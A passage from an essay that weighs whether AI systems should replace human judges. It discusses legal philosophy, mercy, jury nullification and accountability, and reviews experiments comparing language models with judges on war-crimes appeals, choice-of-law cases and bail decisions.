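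Legal positivists hold that law is valid because of its source, not its moral merit. On this view, a machine's rulings are law if the legislature gives them legal force. Avery replies that this settles whether the rulings are valid but not whether people will respect them. Avery is right, but this means that a machine that perfectly imitated a human judge could produce valid law. Whether people would or should accept it remains open.

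### Whether a judge must be able to suffer or answer for a ruling

Weizenbaum's remark that computers have no body and no fear of death can mean either that they will judge badly or that they should not judge people, who have both. Volokh answers the first reading well. He thinks a machine's lack of compassion doesn't matter if evaluators in a blind test find its sentences wiser and more compassionate than a human judge's, because what people need is compassionate judgments.

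His reply does not address the second meaning. The law professor Joshua Davis, whom Avery discusses, argues that those who impose legal judgments must also be subject to the law, and that only conscious beings capable of moral choice can be subject to it. A blind test measures the quality of sentences, so it cannot show whether whoever passed them had the right to.

The law can also do more about accountability than about suffering. A machine can suffer only if it is conscious, and no court can make it conscious. But a legislature could make a minister or a company answer for a machine's rulings, and fine them for carelessness. That might satisfy a tenant who wants someone to answer for a mistake, but not one who thinks the judge itself must have something to lose.

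### Same rulings, different legal system

Even if all three complaints are wrong, replacing a judge with a machine that gives identical rulings might change other things. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass examines this possibility using a concept from computer science. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if an observer cannot tell them apart, so whether they are equivalent depends on who is observing and what they can see.

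For example, one program adds 47 and 85 the way children learn at school, which takes three steps. Another adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second until the second reaches zero, which takes 85 steps. Both give 132, so someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which program ran, but a programmer investigating why her computer has slowed down can. Blass also gives an extreme case of nominal approval, in which a judge plays solitaire and then signs a clerk's draft without reading it. As long as nobody finds out, the legal system treats her ruling like any other, but people would certainly care if they knew.

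Courts have many observers, including the parties, lawyers, journalists and people deciding whether to sue. Blass argues that together they see everything, so no replacement for part of the legal system can be equivalent for all of them. He groups the differences into four kinds: what information the process produces, how the decision-maker reasons, what results people get, and how they can take part. He thinks writers such as Volokh concentrate on results and reasoning and overlook the other two.

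Earlier reforms show that changes to a legal system can have effects nobody foresaw. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to make judges' sentences more consistent. According to Blass, it unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals instead of going to trial and risking a sentence under the new guidelines. Clerks at the US Supreme Court used to write separate memos for their own justices on each request to hear a case. Many justices now share one set of memos, and some people think this change has reduced the number of cases the Court takes.

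Complete equivalence is too strict a standard for deciding whether to allow AI judges. Appointing a new human judge would fail it too, and Blass agrees that a change can be worth making even though somebody will notice it. His argument is more useful for finding effects that a comparison of rulings would miss. Suppose a machine decides every deposit claim exactly as the local judge would have, but for free and within a minute. More tenants might sue, and landlords might run each list of deductions through the program before sending it, rewording it until they win. The tenant would get the same result as before but have nobody to tell her story to. Volokh's evaluators would notice none of this, because they see only the opinions.

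## What experiments show about AI and human judges

Volokh proposes that experts compare judicial opinions without knowing who wrote them. Most researchers have run a simpler test, giving the same case file to human judges and a model, then changing one detail at a time to see which details change the ruling.

### A war-crimes appeal

The law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed an experiment of this kind for human judges. Eric Posner, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran repeated it with a language model in *Judge AI*.

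The case came from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. On appeal he argued that the law covered only help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Thirty-one US federal judges each had an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction. They received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

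Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that did, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn treated the differences between the defendants as legally irrelevant. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

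Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that *Judge AI* reports.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
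| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no consistent effect. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference to its decisions. The students showed the same pattern as GPT-4o.

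GPT-4o did not simply follow the law. Someone who always followed the precedent would uphold every conviction in the top two rows and none in the bottom two, where GPT-4o upheld about three quarters. If both kinds of precedent count equally, GPT-4o followed the precedent about 61 per cent of the time, the students 66 per cent and the judges 40 per cent. The departures were not strictly errors, because the precedents were persuasive, not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned towards upholding because appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

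The judges' figures are also unreliable. Each version of the case had about eight judges, so a figure could have moved by 25 percentage points if two of them had decided differently. The defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. GPT-4o worked from summaries that may have left out the sympathetic details, because the trial judgments averaged 164,000 words, more than it could process.

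Posner and Saran therefore reran the case on newer models, several of which could read the whole file. The defendant's character had some effect in half of the full-file tests, though in one of them the effect was the opposite of that seen in the judges. It had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The rates at which Gemini 3 Pro upheld the decision differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33. A model that always followed the precedent would differ by about 58 and 35, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably following it nearly every time, far more strictly than the students did.

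### Why the model decided more like a student

Posner and Saran offer two explanations. The first is the model's training text, most of which repeats what they call the official story, in which judges apply rules and do not make them. Judges' opinions repeat it too. None of the judges in the experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on such reasons would have little chance to learn that sympathy mattered. The second is that developers may have trained the model to respect the rule of law, which would make it resist suggestions to depart from the rules.

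Posner and Saran tried several prompts to get GPT-4o to weigh sympathy for a defendant, but most made no difference. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should weigh fairness and consequences as well as rules, it gave policy reasons for the same result. Asked how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version of the case. Sympathy had an effect only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a scholar. By their account, it then agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the human judges did.

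GPT-4o resembled the students more closely in its results than in its reasons. Policy came up in 63 per cent of the students' explanations, 16 per cent of the judges' and none of GPT-4o's.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because if it were better, law students would be better than the professionals too. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, where he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

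Most people would not, but that may be because students cannot run a trial or handle a difficult witness, skills this experiment did not test. The students could still be right about the appeal. It is hard to see what practical wisdom would lead judges to uphold more convictions when the precedent pointed the other way. Three of the 31 judges also voted against the result their own reasons supported, which GPT-4o never did. To support their argument, Posner and Saran would need evidence that experience had taught the judges when following a rule does harm, and a case with so few judges cannot provide it.

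### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War-crimes appeals are rare, so in *Silicon Formalism* Posner and Saran also repeated an experiment that used an ordinary accident claim. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run it with 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In the case, a passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

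Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule tells courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a standard and choose whichever state's law has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied the state where the accident happened and made one of the friends more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

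Of the 61 judges, 32 chose the law that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct, about the number expected by chance. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges' choices or GPT-5's.

| Decision-maker | Model released, or judges tested | Share of decisions counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 2017–18 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 8% |
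| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be wrong half the time. Both models that made no errors were at least a year old by December 2026.

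The judges' 48 per cent error rate is open to dispute. In Wyoming, which used a rule, 10 of 13 judges got the expected answer, but in South Dakota, which used a standard, only 22 of 48 did. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires the law of the friends' home state. If it doesn't, some of the 26 judges who chose otherwise may have been using the discretion it allowed. But 14 of those 26 looked at where the friends lived when the case came to court instead of when the accident happened, which Posner and Saran count as a legal error. So the judges made more mistakes than GPT-5, but probably not in half their cases.

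Some of the judges may also have disliked the cap. They applied Kansas law in 31 per cent of cases, when the expected answers called for 46 per cent, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the file required it. The two Wyoming judges who refused to apply it to a Kansas accident both invoked an exception for public policy. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. A judge who departs from current law may be anticipating a later ruling, as Lord Denning did in *Candler*.

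### Different models, different answers

Models followed rules strictly in two experiments, but they can still be biased. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5, on short descriptions of cases. The models showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, which is the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. The effect of a prestigious job or employer was slightly smaller than in people. Such biases could matter more in sentencing, where the law leaves a wide choice, than in deciding which state's law applies.

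Models can also give nearly opposite advice where the law permits more than one course. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Giving advice is different from judging, since a court would normally ask only whether there was a breach and what it cost. But if models differ as much about penalties or good faith, the official who picks the court's model would also be deciding the outcome of thousands of cases.

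Interpreting words causes similar trouble. One US appeal judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Models are trained on so much everyday writing that their answers might reflect how ordinary people use a word. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports that a researcher named Chen tested this idea with more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She found that the models did not interpret texts as people do. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

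Even a single model may give different answers to the same legal question. *Silicon Formalism* cites a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had to say which side should win a legal dispute. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with randomness set to zero. When Posner and Saran repeated their war-crimes runs under the same settings, GPT-4o changed its answer in 24 of 100. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in the accident case, even after they reworded its instructions. That is an improvement, but the accident case had an expected answer, and the contract experiment suggests that models may differ most where there isn't one.

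### What happened when algorithms assessed bail

Bail decisions can be tested differently, because a released defendant later either returns to court or does not. Most programs that estimate the risk of a defendant not returning are simple scoring formulas, not language models, and use recorded facts such as age and past offences. A judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, as Dyevre points out, but may be misled by the defendant's manner or affected by tiredness.

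AUC, a common measure of a risk tool's accuracy, is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend than to a randomly chosen one who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. Studies of six tools used before trial found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which makes them useful but far from perfect.

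The best-known evidence for replacing judges comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who in 2018 trained a program on bail cases in New York. They estimated that following it could cut the number of people in jail by 18.5 to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, or cut crime by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent while jailing just as many people (ranges quoted in Hasday, *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, 2025). "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court.

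The calculation depends on an assumption about what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, which nobody can observe. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss their court date, and jails 40. A simple simulation would apply the same 20 per cent rate to the jailed group and predict that 8 of them would have missed theirs. But if the judge jailed those 40 because they had talked about leaving the state, the true number might be 25, and a program that released them would do much worse than predicted.

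Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using New York's random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, and how those people behave suggests how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions. The researchers studied bail partly because New York law requires judges to consider only the risk of flight. A program that predicts risk could not so easily replace a sentencing judge, who must also consider punishment and deterrence.

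The findings about the judges are harder to dismiss. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk ones facing serious charges. A model trained only to copy the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, perhaps because it copied their general approach without their lapses.

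Human judges have also outperformed the tools. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used scoring formula, made more mistakes than judges did and would have required cash bail more often than necessary. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm and found that some improved on it. These judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor guide to misconduct.

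Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York cases and found that replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where the judges made systematic mistakes improved on human judges alone. Replacing all their decisions had mixed results, which depended on how one weighed jailing people against the risk of releasing them.

The first randomised trial of a risk tool in real courtrooms tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges who did not see it. The trial did not produce the large gains found in the simulations. However, it tested a simple formula that advised a judge, while Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated a stronger program that made the decision. Neither study shows how the stronger program would perform in a real court.

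### Can a few rules reproduce a judge?

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (August 2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues looked for simple rules that would reproduce 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Each set of rules was a decision tree, a short series of questions such as "Is another case pending?" and "Is the defendant under 25?" that leads to a decision on whether to release the defendant without cash bail.

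With no more than five questions in a row, the trees matched between 75 and 100 per cent of a magistrate's decisions, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These figures make the trees look somewhat better than they are. The magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so always predicting refusal would match most decisions. The researchers also left out decisions that no good tree could explain, which made up 2 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate.

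The unexplained decisions are the most relevant to the case for keeping human judges. The researchers read the records for a sample of them and found that every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked, so none looked arbitrary. In some of these cases the magistrate knew something that a program working from the database would have missed, although a language model that read the whole file or a transcript of the hearing might have found it.

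The magistrates followed different rules, so a defendant's freedom could depend on who was on duty. Magistrates 4 and 9 disagreed in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for two different magistrates.

A single program would treat these defendants alike, but somebody would first have to choose whose rules it followed. The researchers do not propose replacing the magistrates. They think people will always need a human to turn to when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual.

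### What counts as accuracy

One must know the right answers to say that a machine judges more accurately than a person. Klerman and Spamann built an expected answer into their experiment, but Posner and Saran still doubted it. Hasday considers three ways an AI judge could be shown to be more accurate.

People might agree that a machine is more accurate than a human judge, as even opponents of automated calling do in baseball, where human umpires get about 8 per cent of calls on balls and strikes wrong. But when a pitch only clips the bottom of the strike zone's front edge, umpires usually call it a ball, as players expect, although the written rule makes it a strike. So even in baseball, somebody had to decide whether the machine should follow the rule or the custom.

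Comparing the results of human and machine judging requires an agreed purpose for the proceeding, a way to measure success, and evidence that the machine does better. Critics of bail algorithms dispute all three. Some say that bail should also reduce racial disparities. Others say that a missed court date is a poor measure of flight, since people also miss court for reasons such as a sick child. Many areas of law, such as negligence, would fail the first requirement because people do not agree on what the law is for.

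Hasday's own proposal avoids this by using appeals. A court would assign cases at random to human and AI judges, and human judges on a higher court would review the rulings without assuming that either kind of judge was better. The kind reversed less often would count as more accurate. Hasday prefers this to Volokh's test of persuasiveness. He suggests the US immigration system as an example. Its 23 appeal judges work only from written records, usually alone, and a federal court must hear any further appeal within its jurisdiction.

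Such a test would need many cases. If the higher court reversed 12 of 100 human rulings and 7 of 100 machine rulings, the gap could easily be due to chance. If it reversed 120 and 70 out of 1,000 each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The higher court would also have to review a random sample of rulings, because the cases people choose to appeal are not typical. The test would not work for rulings that depend on whether a witness seemed truthful, since the higher court sees only the record.

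A deeper limitation of the proposal is that its test would reward agreement with senior judges even when they are mistaken. In the Kansas case, for example, higher-court judges who disliked damage caps might reverse GPT-5 for applying one and uphold a human judge who had found a way round it. Hasday quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark about the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final", and accepts the limitation because the legal system already treats the highest court's answer as correct.

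Hasday's remaining suggestion is to look at how the machine reaches its decisions. If it reproduced the view of most qualified judges, one could apply a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority of nine judges is then right 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But the theorem works in reverse when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. In the South Dakota cases, 46 per cent of judges gave the expected answer. At that rate, a majority of 101 would be right only about a fifth of the time. A machine that copied the majority would therefore do much better than individual judges where their mistakes are scattered, but worse where most of them make the same mistake.

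### What people accept

More accurate rulings might not satisfy the people who receive them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people read about legal proceedings and rated their fairness. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge, a difference the paper calls the human-AI fairness gap. Hasday cites the paper for the point that much of the public might not tolerate less accurate judging.

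The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the person a hearing and when people could understand its decision. It also seemed to depend more on whether people expected an accurate and careful ruling than on whether they thought the judge would understand the person's point of view. If so, better machines could narrow the gap further, provided people believed they were better. Courts could also offer people whose cases they now decide on paper a hearing before a machine. But the participants were only imagining a court case, and a tenant who has just lost $1,500 in a real one may feel differently.

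Baseball offers some evidence from people with something at stake. According to Hasday, arguments over balls and strikes largely stopped after the minor leagues introduced automated calls. In one version, the umpire makes the first call and each team gets a few challenges, losing one only when the machine confirms the umpire's call. Hasday imagines a similar system for courts. A human would decide each case, and the loser could appeal to a machine but would pay the other side's legal fees if the machine upheld the ruling. People would then have a reason to appeal only clear mistakes, leaving close cases to human judges.

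Posner wants humans to keep those cases for another reason. He told his audience in Chicago that when a case could go either way, he wants a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

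## Whether human judges should stay even if machines judge better

Posner wants a person to decide the closest cases for reasons other than the quality of the decision. Such reasons matter most if machines do better on every measure. Suppose AI judges made fewer mistakes than human judges, cost almost nothing and treated like cases alike. Taxpayers in a country that kept its human judges could fairly ask why they were paying more for worse rulings.

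### A country with one judge

Kieffaber gives the most detailed description of a country without human judges. In his imagined republic, founded in 2030, legislators write the statutes and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can consult it before they act. A landlord who plans to keep $400 of a tenant's deposit for a stain on a six-year-old carpet could learn whether the statute allows it and why. The answer is binding, so Judge.AI will rule the same way if the matter comes to court. There are no lawyers or precedents, and anyone who dislikes an answer has to ask the legislature to change the statute.

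Kieffaber aims his argument at textualists, who hold that courts should apply the words of a statute and not the purposes behind it. He relies on three premises:

1. Textualists value their method only because it makes the law predictable.
2. A single machine that announces its rulings in advance makes the law more predictable than human judges can.
3. The remaining objections are moral, and textualists have agreed to keep morality out of judging.

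If all three are true, textualists must welcome Judge.AI. Kieffaber says that a textualist who dislikes it is not really a textualist, but never says that Judge.AI would be good.

Kieffaber tries to show that textualists want only predictability by reducing their other stated aims to it. He argues, for instance, that democracy cannot have freedom or morality as its purpose, because a majority can vote to abolish either. But people can value a say in making the law even though majorities sometimes use it badly. Where a statute has no clear meaning, Kieffaber would let Judge.AI flip a coin, provided it announced the result beforehand and stuck to it. He adds that it could decide every case by coin and still serve the public will better over time than the present system. A textualist would surely object to a machine that flipped coins over clear statutes, however early it published the results.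 Voters could not fix the problem by amending a statute, because the coin flip would not depend on the new words either. So textualists also care about who makes the law.

His claim that the machine would be predictable is stronger. He blames unpredictable law on bias, error and words that have no definite meaning. If one person decided every case, the public would soon learn his habits. No person could hear the roughly 400,000 cases that reach the US federal courts each year, but a machine could. The outcome would still be hard to predict when the facts are disputed. Suppose the landlord truthfully tells Judge.AI that the tenant made the carpet stain, and it says he may deduct $400. If a jury later believes the tenant, who says the stain was already there, the landlord loses even though he asked first. Kieffaber leaves disputed facts to juries and doubts that a machine could reliably tell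 whether a witness was lying. His more futuristic remedy is for people to live inside a computer simulation that records everything they do, which seems excessive for settling disputes like this one.

People could also use Judge.AI to find out what the law is today, but not what it will be later. Kieffaber expects a "culture of amendment", in which citizens' questions expose flaws in the statutes and the legislature keeps correcting them. He admits that law is hard to predict if it changes every day, but replies that courts already adjust it constantly in less visible ways. Still, a landlord who signs a two-year lease could not find out what the rules will be when it ends. People could also hunt for loopholes by trial and error, as Volokh feared rich litigants would. Kieffaber hopes that public-spirited citizens would find the loopholes first, but concedes that some people would suffer before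 the legislature closed them.

The premise about morality is the weakest. Kieffaber calls anyone who makes exceptions, out of mercy or respect for precedent, a "textualist until". He concedes that no human is a textualist on this definition, so a judge who follows the text in 999 cases and departs from it in one loses only the label. He also argues that nobody has produced a complete account of right and wrong, but people can be certain that some things are wrong without one. Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist on the US Supreme Court, said that a judge in Nazi Germany would have to resign. Judge.AI would stay in its post even if the Holocaust were duly enacted.

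Kieffaber takes Scalia's remark as evidence that textualism has no room for morality. The remark is also a reason to want judges who can resign. History supports this reason only modestly, since very few German judges refused to serve under the Nazis. Lothar Kreyssig, who protested in 1940 against the killing of disabled patients, is remembered partly because he was so unusual. Developers could also train a machine to refuse to apply monstrous laws, but a government willing to pass them could retrain one machine more easily than it could replace thousands of judges.

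### What it costs to insist on a human

Kieffaber expects money to decide the matter. He reports that large New York law firms charge $700 an hour for newly qualified lawyers, so the tenant's $1,500 would buy little more than two hours' work. He also recalls *Dioguardi v. Durning* (1944), in which a man who spoke broken English and could not afford a lawyer wrote his own complaint. The trial court threw it out as incomprehensible. An appeal court revived it, but Kieffaber doubts that the man got far. A free machine that could understand him would have helped him more than a wise judge he could not reach.

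For many people, the alternative to an AI judge is no hearing at all, so an AI judge could help them without being better than a human one. Suppose 100 tenants have good claims to their deposits. A human court decides 90 per cent of cases correctly, but the expense and delay deter all but 30 tenants, so 27 get their money back. If 80 would use a free AI court that is right 95 per cent of the time, 76 would get their money back. If that court were right only 70 per cent of the time, 56 still would.

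Landlords have more reason to care about accuracy. If another 100 tenants had bad claims and sued at the same rates, the human court would wrongly order 3 landlords to pay, the better machine 4, and the worse machine 24. Cheap courts bring in bad claims along with good ones, so a country should not accept a much less accurate machine just because more people can use it.

The cost argument is a good reason to offer people an AI judge, but it gives little reason to close the human courts, since a country could run both. Once most people use the free AI service, though, the government might cut funding for the human courts until only rich litigants can endure the wait. Requiring a human in every case is also risky, because the tenant may have a right to a human judge but never get one.

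Some people have thought that machines would replace human judges simply by performing better. Jaap van den Herik, a Dutch professor of law and computing, predicted in 1991 that a computer would take over as judge after giving three months of impeccable advice, whatever anyone thought about it. His colleague Schmidt (2007), in *Ought Computers Adjudicate?*, doubted this because people still hold chess tournaments for humans, although computers play better. The comparison is weak support for keeping human judges, since people play chess for pleasure, which is rarely why they go to court.

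Schmidt's general test is more useful. In his model, an organisation stays legitimate only while people get at least as much value from it, financial or otherwise, as they put in. This must hold separately for its managers, its staff and the public, as well as for everyone together, so a justice ministry's savings could not make up for a loss to litigants. An AI court might still pass if most tenants care more about getting their deposits back than about talking to a judge. Schmidt also dismisses the objection that existing law requires human judges, because legislatures can change that law.

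### Judges who could change places with the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) set aside the usual defence of human judges, that they catch disastrous errors which machines miss. They expect that defence to "wear thin as technology evolves". Their own defence would hold even if machines never made a mistake.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving could be the defendant next year. She judges with that possibility in mind, and the verdict is a form of self-government because citizens are judging one another. A machine, they say, can never trade places with the person it judges, and they conclude that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their objection differs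 from Davis's, which was that a machine is not subject to the law at all.

Many human judges cannot trade places with the people they judge either. Governments do not deport their own citizens, so an immigration judge who is a citizen will never face the order she imposes. A well-paid judge could in theory fall behind on her rent, but she is unlikely to worry about it much. The principle rules out some existing courts if the exchange has to be a real possibility, and it gives defendants less protection if the exchange only has to be imaginable.

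The principle fits juries better than professional judges, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their main example, though they accept that juries were not historically created for this reason. Even there, its reach is limited, because more than nine in ten criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, without a jury.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) opposes AI judges on other grounds but rejects this objection. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* argues that role reversal serves further ends, which a country might achieve under AI judges without it. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they and their friends will never bear. An AI judge has no friends to favor, and the legislators who adopted it would have to live under its rulings.

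This reply fails if role reversal matters in itself. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that it gives a duty-based reason to keep human judges, which holds even if machines produce better results in every respect. But they then defend role reversal by its effect, which is to make judges capable of mercy. That again raises Ebrahimi Afrouzi's question of whether a country could have mercy without human judges.

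### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think a legal system could not do without human judges entirely, because mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Brennan-Marquez lectured on this in February 2026, and UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the reasoning that justice gives people what they deserve, but mercy is undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. However, the summary claims only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

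Mercy usually softens a general rule that would be too harsh in a particular case. According to *Mercy in Context*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum compares mercy to reading a novel, in which the reader comes to understand what a character did through the whole story of her life. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, likewise believes that a judge must be able to empathise with people's failings and follies, and that AI cannot (*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Scottish Legal News, 2026).

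A language model can read a defendant's life story and recommend a shorter sentence because of it, but it is harder to say whether that is mercy. If the model shortens the sentence of every thief who stole to feed a child, such thieves can demand the reduction, and it becomes part of what they deserve. If it shortens sentences at random, the reductions are undeserved, but nobody would call them merciful. Both cases seem to lack somebody who was entitled to punish and chose not to.

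The person who shows mercy need not be the trial judge. Presidents and governors already pardon people whom courts have sentenced. A country could let machines pass every sentence and give a human board the power to reduce any of them. This would preserve mercy even if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right that no machine can show it. However, the board would have to read the files properly, and prisoners would wait longer for an answer.

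Kieffaber would rather have no mercy than unpredictable mercy. He discusses Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who gets five years in prison for stealing bread for his family. Kieffaber suggests that Valjean stole partly because he hoped a judge would pity him. Under Judge.AI, he would have known not to expect pity, so he would not have stolen the bread or gone to prison. But by Kieffaber's own account the family was almost certain to starve without food, so deterring Valjean would have left the children hungry.

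A better objection to mercy is that judges give it to people they like. In the war-crimes experiment, judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unrepentant. One could call their leniency towards other defendants mercy or favouritism. Mercy also affects what it means for a machine to judge "better". If every departure from the law counts as a mistake, so does every act of mercy, and part of the machine's advantage could come from being stricter.

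### The jury's power to acquit

An American jury can acquit in defiance of the law, which lawyers call nullification, and the prosecution cannot appeal. Some northern juries used this power before the Civil War to free people who had helped others escape slavery. In the twentieth century, all-white juries in the South used it to free white men who had killed Black people.

Nullification protects people from an unjust law only if somebody outside the government can use it. Juries have used it for both good and bad purposes, so a government might prefer to program a machine to acquit only in the good cases. The government would then be deciding when to forgive breaches of its own laws, even if it made the machine lenient.

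This is a strong reason to keep juries in criminal trials, but only a weak one to keep judges, because a machine could run the trial, explain the law and pass sentence while twelve citizens kept the power to refuse to convict. It also has little bearing on the dispute over the tenant's deposit, where setting the law aside for one side would take money from the other.

### Someone to answer for the ruling

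A common argument for keeping human judges is that they can answer for their decisions and machines cannot. Judges in the United States do this by signing their names, publishing their reasons, and facing appeals, criticism and, in some states, elections. But a person who loses because of a judge's mistake generally cannot sue the judge.

A legislature could demand more than this from the minister or company responsible for a machine. Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, has argued that robots and algorithms should be traceable to their creators, as summarized in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) by Courtney Cox, who teaches law at Fordham University. Unless a statute assigned responsibility in advance, the company could blame the ministry's instructions, the ministry could blame the company's data, and they would send the tenant back and forth.

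Even under a good statute, the minister could explain why the country uses the machine and how often it makes mistakes, but unlike a judge, she would not have decided that this tenant should lose. For a $1,500 claim, compensation and a correction are probably enough. But when a court sends someone to prison for thirty years, it also condemns him. Many people believe that a person should have to reach that conclusion and say it to his face, even if a machine would be faster and more accurate.

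### Trust and taking part

Crootof quotes four concerns about AI adjudication from Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman: incomprehensibility, datafication, disillusionment and alienation. They connect these with four aspects of human judging, which are understanding, adaptation, trust and participation. In the deposit case, the tenant might not understand the ruling. The court might rely on whatever its data record and fail to adapt when tenancies change. The tenant and her neighbours might lose faith in the courts, or feel that the law was no longer their concern.

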